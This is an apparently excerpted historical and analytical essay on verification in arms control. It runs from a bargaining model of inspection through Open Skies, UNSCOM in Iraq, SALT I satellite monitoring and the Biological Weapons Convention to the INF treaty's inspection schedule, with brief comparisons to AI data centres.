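This inequality covers open betrayal, in which A exploits what it has learned or B expels the inspectors and starts arming. Neither will keep a deal worth less to it than its best way of breaking it. In the example, B can secure 3.3 by expelling the inspectors and arming. That leaves 6.7 for A, so if x rises above 6.7, no division of the 10 will satisfy both.

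Suppose that every ten points of extra detection add 0.1 to A's payoff from conflict and take 0.1 from B's.

| Chance of detection | A's payoff from conflict | Enough to deter B? | Safe for B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no inspectors) | 6.5 | No | Yes |
| 40% | 6.6 | No | Yes |
| 50% | 6.7 | No | Just |
| 60% | 6.8 | No | No |
| 70% | 6.9 | Just | No |
| 80% | 7.0 | Yes | No |

B can accept detection of up to 50 per cent, but A needs at least 70 per cent. A needs more than the original 50 per cent because inspection has improved its alternative to the deal. It must now keep a larger share to stay in the deal, which leaves less to offer B. The two sides therefore end up in an arms race that both would rather avoid, even though each knows exactly what the other wants.

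If the same inspections revealed less, so that ten points of detection added only 0.04 to A's payoff, any detection level between 55 and 80 per cent would allow a deal. If they revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. This suggests that negotiators gain more by changing what inspectors can see than by arguing over the number of inspectors.

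The model does not show whether inspection or disarmament should come first, because A offers B a better settlement in return for restraint and never gives up weapons. But x depends on the weapons A has, so it is highest if inspectors arrive while A's arsenal is intact. As the case for matched steps assumes, x falls as A disarms, but A's ability to respond if B cheats falls too.

The model also assumes that both sides know all these values, but real governments do not. A government that overestimates how much inspectors would reveal may refuse a safe deal.

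### Secrets kept near the weapons

How much inspectors reveal depends partly on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into bombs. Fissile material comes from a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Bomb assembly is small work that a state could do on almost any military base, so inspectors would have to visit many bases and would see everything else there. (An AI data centre raises a similar difficulty if inspectors who check how a company uses its chips can also see its designs.)

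A state may want to hide its weakness as well as its targets. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed French security under the Locarno treaty of 1925, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the guarantee if it learned how low the stocks were. Goodwill in the inspectors would not have prevented that loss of confidence. The powers did limit large warships, which they could count without inspectors because nobody can build a battleship in secret.

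American officials tried early on to work out which side would lose more from inspection. In a 1951 estimate quoted in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, the CIA found that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The agency expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which it knew little. The CIA expected the United States to gain more on general matters, such as economic conditions and the quality of weapons and training, because Soviet society was closed.

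### Open Skies

On 21 July 1955, at the Geneva summit, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their whole territories. The idea came from a panel on American vulnerabilities that met at Quantico, Virginia, in June and called for free overflights and mutual inspection of military installations, according to an editors' note in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*. Several of Eisenhower's advisers, including Harold Stassen, Nelson Rockefeller and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed it in Paris and recommended it to him by telegram on 19 July.

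The next evening they met Eisenhower at his villa in Geneva. Livingston Merchant, a State Department official who was there, recalled in an account the department later published that nobody argued against the proposal. They debated only whether the president should present it on its own or as part of a general statement on disarmament. They agreed to keep it secret from the rest of the American delegation and from the British and French, apart from some hints.

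In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) said that no known method of inspection could make certain that nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and that many past proposals went further than inspection could support. He then proposed to the Soviet delegates that each country give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", from one end of its territory to the other. Each would also provide facilities for aerial reconnaissance, so that the other could take as many pictures as it liked and study them at home.

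He wanted both to start immediately, as protection against surprise attack. The United States would then test a system of inspection and reporting and, "when that system is proved", reduce its armaments as far as the system could assure results. This put inspection first more fully than Baruch's plan did, since it asked for nearly complete exposure and set no target level of armaments.

The British and French leaders praised the speech, and Bulganin, who was presiding, was polite about it. At the buffet afterwards, Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, politely rejected the plan. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet*, described Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the plan was little more than a way of collecting intelligence, and would merely confirm the fragmentary information that the two intelligence services already had.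 He argued that the right way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, which this plan would leave as they were or even let grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

### Target lists

Khrushchev's objection had more substance than the American delegation acknowledged. According to SIPRI's 1985 chapter, the United States had all the weapons it needed in 1955 for a nuclear attack on Soviet forces, but it lacked accurate and complete data on where those forces were. The Strategic Air Command, which would have flown the bombers, had a rapidly growing list of targets and intelligence so poor that it encouraged "creative guesswork". SIPRI concluded that Open Skies would have strengthened the weakest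 part of American plans for nuclear war. The bomber crews needed such information even if it only confirmed what the intelligence services suspected.

The Air Force was already trying to get such information without permission. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, it had been testing balloons that carried cameras, and on 23 March 1955 it assigned a first reconnaissance of Soviet territory to the Strategic Air Command. That command was also responsible for bombing the Soviet Union in a war.

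The exchange was equal in form only. Soviet planes could have photographed American bases, but the Soviet Union already knew more about these and had far fewer bombers that could reach them. A Soviet planner could reasonably have concluded that Open Skies would make an American first strike more likely to succeed while doing little for his own side. This does not mean that the United States intended to attack. Khrushchev's son recalled in American Heritage that people in both countries feared the other would strike first, and SIPRI found solid evidence that senior American officials took this fear seriously. If both sides had good intentions, the photographs would have eased the fear.

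Open Skies is also an extreme case. It would have exposed everything at once through a complete blueprint and unlimited photography, whereas inspectors stationed at one factory gate learn about one factory. The Soviet refusal in 1955 is therefore weak evidence on whether narrower inspection would have been dangerous. Within a few years, American satellites were photographing Soviet bases without Soviet consent, and no attack followed. That is some evidence that the worst fear was exaggerated, though by then the Soviet Union had more means of retaliating.

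### Did Eisenhower expect a refusal?

SIPRI reports that many people believe Eisenhower made the offer knowing that the Soviet Union would reject it. Coe and Vaynman write that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for their own country, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave them the moral high ground. The secrecy before the speech fits this reading, because a surprise announcement to the world's press is a poor way to prepare for a negotiation.

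Some evidence suggests that the Open Skies offer was sincere. Eisenhower went on arguing for the plan at the buffet, where he had no audience to impress. The United States submitted an outline of it to the UN subcommittee on 30 August and, after Bulganin objected, offered in October to include overseas bases, according to the chronology held by ICAAD. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to endorse giving the idea priority, and Bulganin declined again on 1 February 1956. But the United States would also have kept repeating the offer if it had wanted Moscow to take the blame for refusing.

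*Open Skies*, a study of Eisenhower's proposal and its later revival, says the proposal was meant to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament and, if it accepted, to lift the secrecy around its military. Washington would have gained whether Moscow accepted or refused, as it would have with Strauss's plan of the previous January. Eisenhower therefore did not need to predict the reply, and his advisers could have supported the proposal unanimously without agreeing on what the reply would be.

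Whether the president had offered the exchange in good faith hardly mattered to the Soviet Union. Either way, the Strategic Air Command would have had the photographs, and later presidents would have inherited them.

### The treaty of 1992

Governments did not sign an Open Skies treaty until 1992, after the Cold War had ended (Swissinfo, 2025). It took effect in 2002 and covered more than thirty countries in Europe and North America. It was much more limited than Eisenhower's plan. Each country had to accept a fixed number of flights a year, with its own observers on board. The cameras could show a tank but not fine detail, and any party could buy copies of the pictures.

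The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, and that it appeared to use the pictures to plan strikes on infrastructure in America and Europe. Russia left in December 2021, saying that the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their pictures from Washington. By then each government was accusing the other of using inspection to gather intelligence, so the fear of exposure is not limited to the weaker side or to closed societies. But the treaty had worked for nearly two decades, and relations between the two governments were already bad when they left.

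### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up for destruction under international supervision. It created a body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to oversee this and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. Sanctions on Iraqi trade would continue until Iraq complied.

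Iraq declared only part of what it had. In the summer of 1991 it destroyed much of the rest with no inspectors present and few records, and it admitted to some of this the following year. It also hid most of its biological weapons programme until 1995, when one of President Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law defected after a family dispute. Iraq then had to prove that it no longer had things it had previously denied having.

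Inspectors could dig up the remains of missiles and count some of them, but they could not check destroyed liquids this way. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectorate that had replaced UNSCOM, told the Security Council that there was no convincing evidence of the destruction. If Iraq had let inspectors watch it, they could have settled the question at the time.

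Inspectors could confirm South Africa's disarmament afterwards because it had kept its uranium accounts. Iraq's was harder to confirm because it had poor records and a history of false declarations, and because someone with a small sample of anthrax can grow more. The two cases suggest that a state can safely disarm first only if it keeps evidence that inspectors can check.

### Inspectors and spies

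Iraq had a reason to obstruct the inspectors even after it had stopped hiding weapons. During the 1990s the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

In Iraq, the sites that inspectors most needed to see also held secrets that mattered to the regime's security. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, and a tour would have revealed how his guards protected him. Almost every case of obstruction involved sites like these. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors'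 latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the services that guarded Saddam. No inspectors worked there for almost four years. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had been so good at hiding things that a lack of evidence did not surprise them. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles or active programmes.

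Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz found no evidence for a common explanation of Saddam's behaviour, that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, and a good deal of evidence against it. They argue that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and that there would have been no war.

This goes too far. Iraq was hiding real programmes in the early 1990s, and Coe and Vaynman accept that it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq would have had reason to keep inspectors away from that work even if none of them had been spies. In late 2002 Iraq let inspectors back in, including into the palaces, and the invasion still went ahead.

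It is also unclear what Iraq would have gained by opening up to inspectors. In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In the model's terms, A was offering B no larger share in return for admitting inspectors, so B would have refused even if inspections had revealed only a little.

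Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, proved it at modest cost. But that team worked in an occupied country, after Saddam's government had fallen and with many of its officials in custody. Its success shows that inspectors with complete access could have learned the truth, but not that a ruler with armed enemies at home could have survived granting it.

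Saddam feared inspections, but it is harder to establish that they harmed him. The coup plots of the 1990s failed, and the army that removed him in 2003 did not need information from inspectors to reach Baghdad. His resistance to inspections probably hurt him more, because it helped persuade American officials that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but it borrowed staff and equipment from national governments, including the United States, which was trying to overthrow Saddam. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state shield unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection, a practice called managed access. This limits what a dishonest inspector can learn, so the state does not have to rely solely on the inspectors' neutrality.

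## Can satellites and other outside monitoring replace inspectors?

Managed access limits what inspectors can learn once they are inside. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union instead limited only weapons and activities that each could already observe from outside the other's territory. In principle, neither side had to admit inspectors before the other gave something up, because the monitoring was already under way and needed no permission.

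Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains why agreements verified from outside avoid the trade-off between verification and security that she and Coe had described. If satellites already photograph a missile base, using those photographs to check a treaty reveals nothing new that would help an attacker. But the parties can limit only what their instruments can detect.

### From the U-2 to the satellite

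In July 1956, a year after Khrushchev rejected Open Skies, the CIA began photographing Soviet territory from the U-2, a jet that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Its pilots made about two dozen flights before a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960. By then American engineers had nearly finished a replacement. In August 1960 a satellite from the secret CORONA programme sent down its first capsule of film, and an Air Force plane caught it by its parachute near Hawaii. The film in that capsule covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

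The Soviet Union objected to satellites as it had to aircraft. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the 1985 study, Soviet officials treated the space above their country as its airspace, while the Americans compared space to the high seas. The Soviet position was awkward because the Earth turns beneath a satellite's orbit, so the space above any country keeps changing. The United States had expected the protest, so it publicised the civilian benefits of satellites, such as surveys of climate and natural resources, and forbade officials to reveal what its satellite cameras could see. It also began work on a weapon that could attack Soviet satellites if the Soviet Union attacked American ones.

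In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its objection without explanation. SIPRI thinks this was most likely because Soviet leaders saw that satellites would help them watch American forces and follow crises elsewhere. The Cuban missile crisis had also just given both governments a reason to reduce tension. American silence probably helped, since Soviet officials who favoured satellites did not have to defend them while the Americans boasted publicly about theirs.

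Satellites gave the United States the targeting information that Khrushchev had feared it would get from Open Skies. SIPRI described them as the most important source of data for American target planning. The Soviet Union kept refusing flights by aircraft, which it could shoot down, but it probably accepted satellites because it could not easily stop them and because by 1963 it had its own. In effect, inspection came before disarmament, without the lagging side's consent.

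### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks produced the first major agreement to limit only what each side could detect from outside. A nuclear explosion in the air, under water or in space leaves traces that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion may leave only a tremor, which seismographs could not always distinguish from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site to be sure.

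At first the Americans wanted the right to inspect any unidentified tremor. They then asked to visit only a fraction, and later a fixed 20 a year, according to SIPRI. Under President Kennedy they lowered the demand to between 10 and 20, then eight, then seven, with an undisclosed fallback of six. The Soviet Union raised its offer from none to three and went no higher. It also suggested "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on each country's territory that foreign scientists could visit to collect data. The United States did not accept the idea.

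American officials called the number of inspections a technical question, while Soviet officials called it a political one. Daley (2026) agrees with the Soviet officials in *Proving the Negative*, writing that both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

A simple calculation supports him. It assumes that seismographs record 50 unexplained tremors in a year, that five of these are secret tests, and that inspectors pick tremors to visit at random and always recognise a test. The table gives the chance that they catch at least one test, both in this case and if better instruments leave only 15 tremors unexplained.

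| Visits a year | 50 unexplained tremors | 15 unexplained tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 74% |
| 7 | 55% | 98% |
| 20 | 93% | 100% |

With 50 unexplained tremors, seven visits are about twice as likely to succeed as three. Better instruments help even more. If they cut the number of unexplained tremors to 15, three visits are more likely to succeed than seven among 50. The black boxes might therefore have been worth more to the United States than the four extra inspections it was demanding. Seismologists could not say whether a 55 per cent chance of success was enough, since that depends on what a state would gain by cheating and lose by being caught. A growing number of American experts thought that three inspections would deter violations.

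The example leaves out tests that produce no noticeable tremor. Engineers can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so inspectors don't know where to look. Daley notes that this technique was real but that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions that most favoured a cheat, while supporters emphasised how hard the technique would be to carry out.

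In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which a ban would have required inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and all the later tests were underground.

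### Counting silos

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. It wanted inspectors at missile bases and also at space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets for both. Moscow refused. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969, took a different approach. Intensive research went into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

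On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both used the same system of checks. Under Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation reprinted in 2021, each party would verify compliance with its own "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. The ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could presumably keep the roof.

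According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, no earlier treaty had forbidden interference with such instruments. The Soviet Union, which had shot down the U-2, was now promising not to interfere with American satellites. Yet neither agreement mentions satellites or defines national technical means, although the negotiators defined radars and missile types in great detail. SIPRI attributes these omissions to both sides. The Americans did not want to discuss their more sensitive instruments and feared that anything missing from a list would lose its protection. According to American negotiators, Moscow was unwilling to recognise listening stations in third countries.

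| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Launchers on submarines if the side scraps older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Warheads (no limit) | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

The SALT I negotiators counted launchers because satellites could count them. A missile silo is large, slow to build and impossible to move. The agreement did not state how many land-based launchers each side had. It banned the construction of new ones after 1 July 1972, and the Soviet total was an American estimate. Moscow did not hand over official figures for its launchers and bombers until the SALT II talks, when its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, remarked that this had "repealed four hundred years of Russian history". In 1972 satellites had made both such a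 declaration and a baseline inspection to check it unnecessary.

Under the submarine limits, a side that wanted more launchers at sea had to scrap an equal number of older ones, starting when the replacement submarine began its sea trials. Satellites could observe both the new submarine and the scrapping, so neither side had to act first and trust the other to follow.

The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because limits on them would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union objected, and the American delegation withdrew its proposal, saying only that it would consider deployment of such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Mobile missiles were one reason negotiators returned to on-site inspection in 1987.

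### The warheads nobody counted

A silo looks much the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. In 1968 the United States began testing missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target (MIRVs). These missiles gave it a lead in warheads even though the Soviet Union had more launchers. The figures in the last row of the table come from a letter that Alexander Haig, deputy to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, wrote in June 1972 to explain why the agreement was acceptable.

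Verification explains only part of the decision to leave warheads out. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how officials distinguished between deploying MIRVs and testing them. Inspectors would have had to look inside the missiles to verify a ban on deployment, while radar and satellites could probably have verified a ban on testing by observing the test flights. However, the two sides had to agree on a testing ban before either had finished its tests.

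Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed such a ban in 1969 as part of a plan to "stop where we are". The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate suspension of new offensive and defensive deployments. Nixon would not let Smith present the plan. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead, and, as Smith suspected, they included on-site inspection in their own MIRV proposal so that Moscow would refuse it. Whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan is unknown. The Soviet delegation did not bring up MIRVs in the exploratory talks of late 1969, and in 1970 it proposed a ban on making and deploying them, with no on-site inspection.

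The American lead did not last, because the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Smith's agency had predicted in 1969 that 400 of the largest Soviet missiles might eventually carry 3,200 warheads. Smith had warned that if some weapons were left unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Interim Agreement did so by leaving warheads and bombers unlimited, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes.

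### Evidence that Washington could not show

The United States could see Soviet silos but could not reveal how, because Kennedy had made satellite photography secret in 1961. He feared that Moscow would treat satellites as it had treated the U-2, especially if Washington admitted to spying from space. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, some advisers objected that secrecy would make the programme easier to portray as illicit. Officials debated for most of the next two decades whether to tell the public, American allies or even Moscow about it.

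Secrecy probably made it easier for Moscow to accept satellites, but it also made arms control harder to defend in the United States. Senators had to approve agreements whose verification depended on satellites that officials could not mention in public. In 1978, with SALT II approaching, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to declassify the satellites' existence so that the government could answer questions about verification. President Carter acknowledged them in a speech on 1 October.

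The change was small. Three days earlier, the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, had told its staff in *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) that other security rules still applied and that the office itself was "still not officially admissible". Carter could say satellites checked Soviet compliance, but he did not release photographs to prove it. SIPRI thought pictures might have supported his case for SALT II, which the Senate never ratified. The CORONA archive stayed classified until the 1990s, when a presidential order, *Release of Imagery Acquired by Space-Based National Intelligence Reconnaissance Systems*, opened it.

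Secrecy is a general weakness of outside monitoring. Vaynman cites research by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that governments hesitate to reveal violations when doing so would also reveal how they detected them. A government that relies on spy satellites often has to ask others to trust its claims, whereas international inspectors can publish a report.

Outside monitoring also depends on how easily the other side can hide. A state has to attack a photographic satellite or build elaborate camouflage to avoid being seen by it. But American antennas also picked up telemetry, the data that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight, and a state can hide that by encrypting it. Telemetry helped analysts estimate how heavy a load a missile could carry, which SALT II limited, and how accurate the missile was, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet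 Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but the parties disagreed about when it did. In January 1984 President Reagan formally accused Moscow of breaking the rule.

### The biological weapons ban

In April 1972, six weeks before the SALT agreements, the United States, the Soviet Union and other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention. They promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to destroy any they had within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. In effect, the treaty put disarmament first, and it did not provide for inspectors at any stage. A state that suspected another of cheating could consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

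The American government knew that it could not verify the ban on biological weapons. According to SIPRI, its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained in 1976 that the weapons were of questionable use and that having them would not significantly affect the balance between nuclear powers. The United States also gave up little by signing, since Nixon had already ended its programme in 1969. A Soviet commentary on the convention claimed that biological weapons "can be controlled without particular difficulty" and did not require far-reaching inspection.

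Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme. During the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that ostensibly developed vaccines and medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that it had existed.

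Satellites could not have settled the matter, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look the same from above. Inspectors would have had a better chance, but the job would still have been hard. American and British experts, who knew where to look thanks to Pasechnik, saw strong signs of weapons work when they visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied it.

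The American judgement of 1976 was partly right. The Soviet programme did not change the nuclear balance, and the United States had already decided that it did not want these weapons. But the convention failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history. A state can accept an unverifiable ban only if it would remain secure when others cheat, and the United States could not have counted on that with nuclear weapons. Later talks on adding checks to the convention also failed, partly over commercial secrets and research on defences against disease.

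### Which weapons can be watched from outside?

Missiles and germs differ in two ways that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined in a 2023 study of 24 military technologies. The first, which they call distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a state makes and deploys it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

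Vaynman and Volpe combine two factors, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability determines how much monitoring a state needs, and integration determines how much damage inspectors could do. When a technology has many uses, inspecting it can expose many unrelated secrets.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian technology | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Outside monitoring or tightly limited visits, as with warships |
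| Hard to tell from civilian technology | Intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate, as with nuclear material | Almost no agreements, as with biotechnology since the 1950s |

Outside monitoring works best for weapons in the top left of the table, which an observer can recognise and which are not built into the wider economy. Being recognisable matters more than being separate from the economy. The limits on battleships between the wars needed no inspectors because big guns and heavy armour set warships apart from civilian ships, even though the two share much of their technology. In eight of the cases that Vaynman and Volpe studied, states limited widely used technologies with only their own intelligence to monitor compliance. Wide use becomes a serious obstacle when outside monitoring is not enough and inspectors are also needed.

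Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence is the change in missile talks between 1964 and 1972. In a 1962 estimate, American intelligence analysts identified the main Soviet space facilities but noted that the space and military programmes shared rockets and launch sites. By 1971 the Soviet Union was putting military missiles in silos and launching larger rockets into space from well-known sites, and analysts could easily tell the two apart. Washington then stopped demanding inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this had little to do with better satellites. They may be understating the satellites' role, since silos helped analysts identify military missiles only if they could see them.

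The evidence on anti-satellite weapons is less clear. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the technology made agreement impossible. But SIPRI reported that other analysts had made a strong case that a ban was verifiable, and that many officials in the administration opposed any such agreement. If both points are right, the administration's concern about verification was at least partly an excuse for rejecting a ban.

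A technology's place in the table can also change. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to tell apart, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspection of satellites. By the 1980s armies and businesses relied on satellites for navigation, communications and much else. Daley places large AI data centres between missiles and germs because they are visible from outside but have many lawful uses. Better instruments can help with the first property by letting states detect smaller objects or watch them more often, as Vaynman points out, but states can also use new technology to hide. When the Soviet Union began putting long-range missiles on trucks and trains in the 1980s, its rivals could no longer count them by counting silos.

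## Why the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in 1987

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, which could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres, far enough to reach all of Western Europe. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in NATO countries, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on these weapons that autumn. Both sides' missiles travelled by road, and satellites could not reliably count the launchers because crews could move them at night. In 1987 the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the missiles and let inspectors into both countries.

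### Inspecting exercises before weapons

On 15 January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since March 1985, proposed that all states give up nuclear weapons by the end of the century, with on-site inspection where necessary. In the first stage the superpowers would halve their long-range nuclear forces and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces the plan to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, whose officers had drafted it in secret. The plan would have removed the Western nuclear weapons that offset Soviet superiority in conventional forces. The Reagan administration gave no positive reply. The proposal alone showed little about Soviet views on inspection, since Khrushchev had also offered full access as part of a plan few expected to succeed.

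The Stockholm talks are better evidence. Thirty-five states had been meeting there since January 1984 to reduce the danger of surprise attack in Europe, and NATO wanted inspectors at large military exercises. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, debated whether to allow them. Coe and Vaynman report that Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator, thought inspections would teach Moscow important things about American forces. Akhromeyev objected that Western inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, "all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and in September he went to Stockholm to announce the new position himself.

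The Stockholm agreement required states to announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead. A state that doubted what was happening could send a four-person inspection team, which the host could not refuse. A state could inspect any one member of the opposing alliance only once a year, and all the participants together carried out five such inspections in 1987, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American agency that later ran the missile inspections.

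The agreement did not limit any weapons. Soviet diplomats since Gromyko had treated inspection without disarmament as espionage, but their government now accepted it on a small scale. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* noted that Moscow had never before given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep in its territory.

### Separating the missiles from everything else

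At a summit in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev and Reagan agreed that each side would keep only 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, with none in Europe. But Gorbachev treated these missiles, long-range weapons and missile defence as one package, so the summit broke down over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme.

In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, told Soviet leaders that the package would block progress. After their visit Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote a memorandum recommending that Moscow deal with the missiles separately (National Security Archive, 2019). His reasons were mostly political. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, and Moscow was about to resume nuclear tests, which would damage its image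 in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day, 26 February. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet draft convention in 1946, made the formal proposal.

In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough inspection system than Washington was prepared to accept. He also agreed that the treaty would cover shorter-range missiles, including 239 new SS-23s that, by Soviet accounts, had a range of only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. In July he accepted the worldwide elimination of both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles.

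### Dates for missiles and dates for inspectors

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. The schedule in the table comes from the treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987).

| Time | Missiles | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Each side keeps its missiles | Each side lists its missiles and sites as of 1 November 1987 |
| Day 1 | Production and flight tests stop, and destruction begins | Satellites watch, and neither side may hide missiles from them |
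| Day 30 | Destruction continues | Updated lists are due, baseline inspections begin, and permanent monitors may start work at one factory on each side |
| Day 90 | Deployed shorter-range missiles are at destruction sites | Baseline inspections end and short-notice inspections begin, up to 20 a year |
| 18 months | No shorter-range missiles remain | Inspectors watch destruction throughout and may visit each site within 60 days of its closure |
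| 29 months | Each side has intermediate-range missiles for at most 200 warheads | Unchanged |
| 3 years | No missiles remain | Up to 15 short-notice inspections a year |
| 8 years | Ban continues | Up to 10 a year |
| 13 years | Ban continues | Inspection ends |

The treaty opened 130 Soviet sites, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 American sites, most in the United States and the rest in Western Europe. Harahan calculates that the two sides together could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first year.

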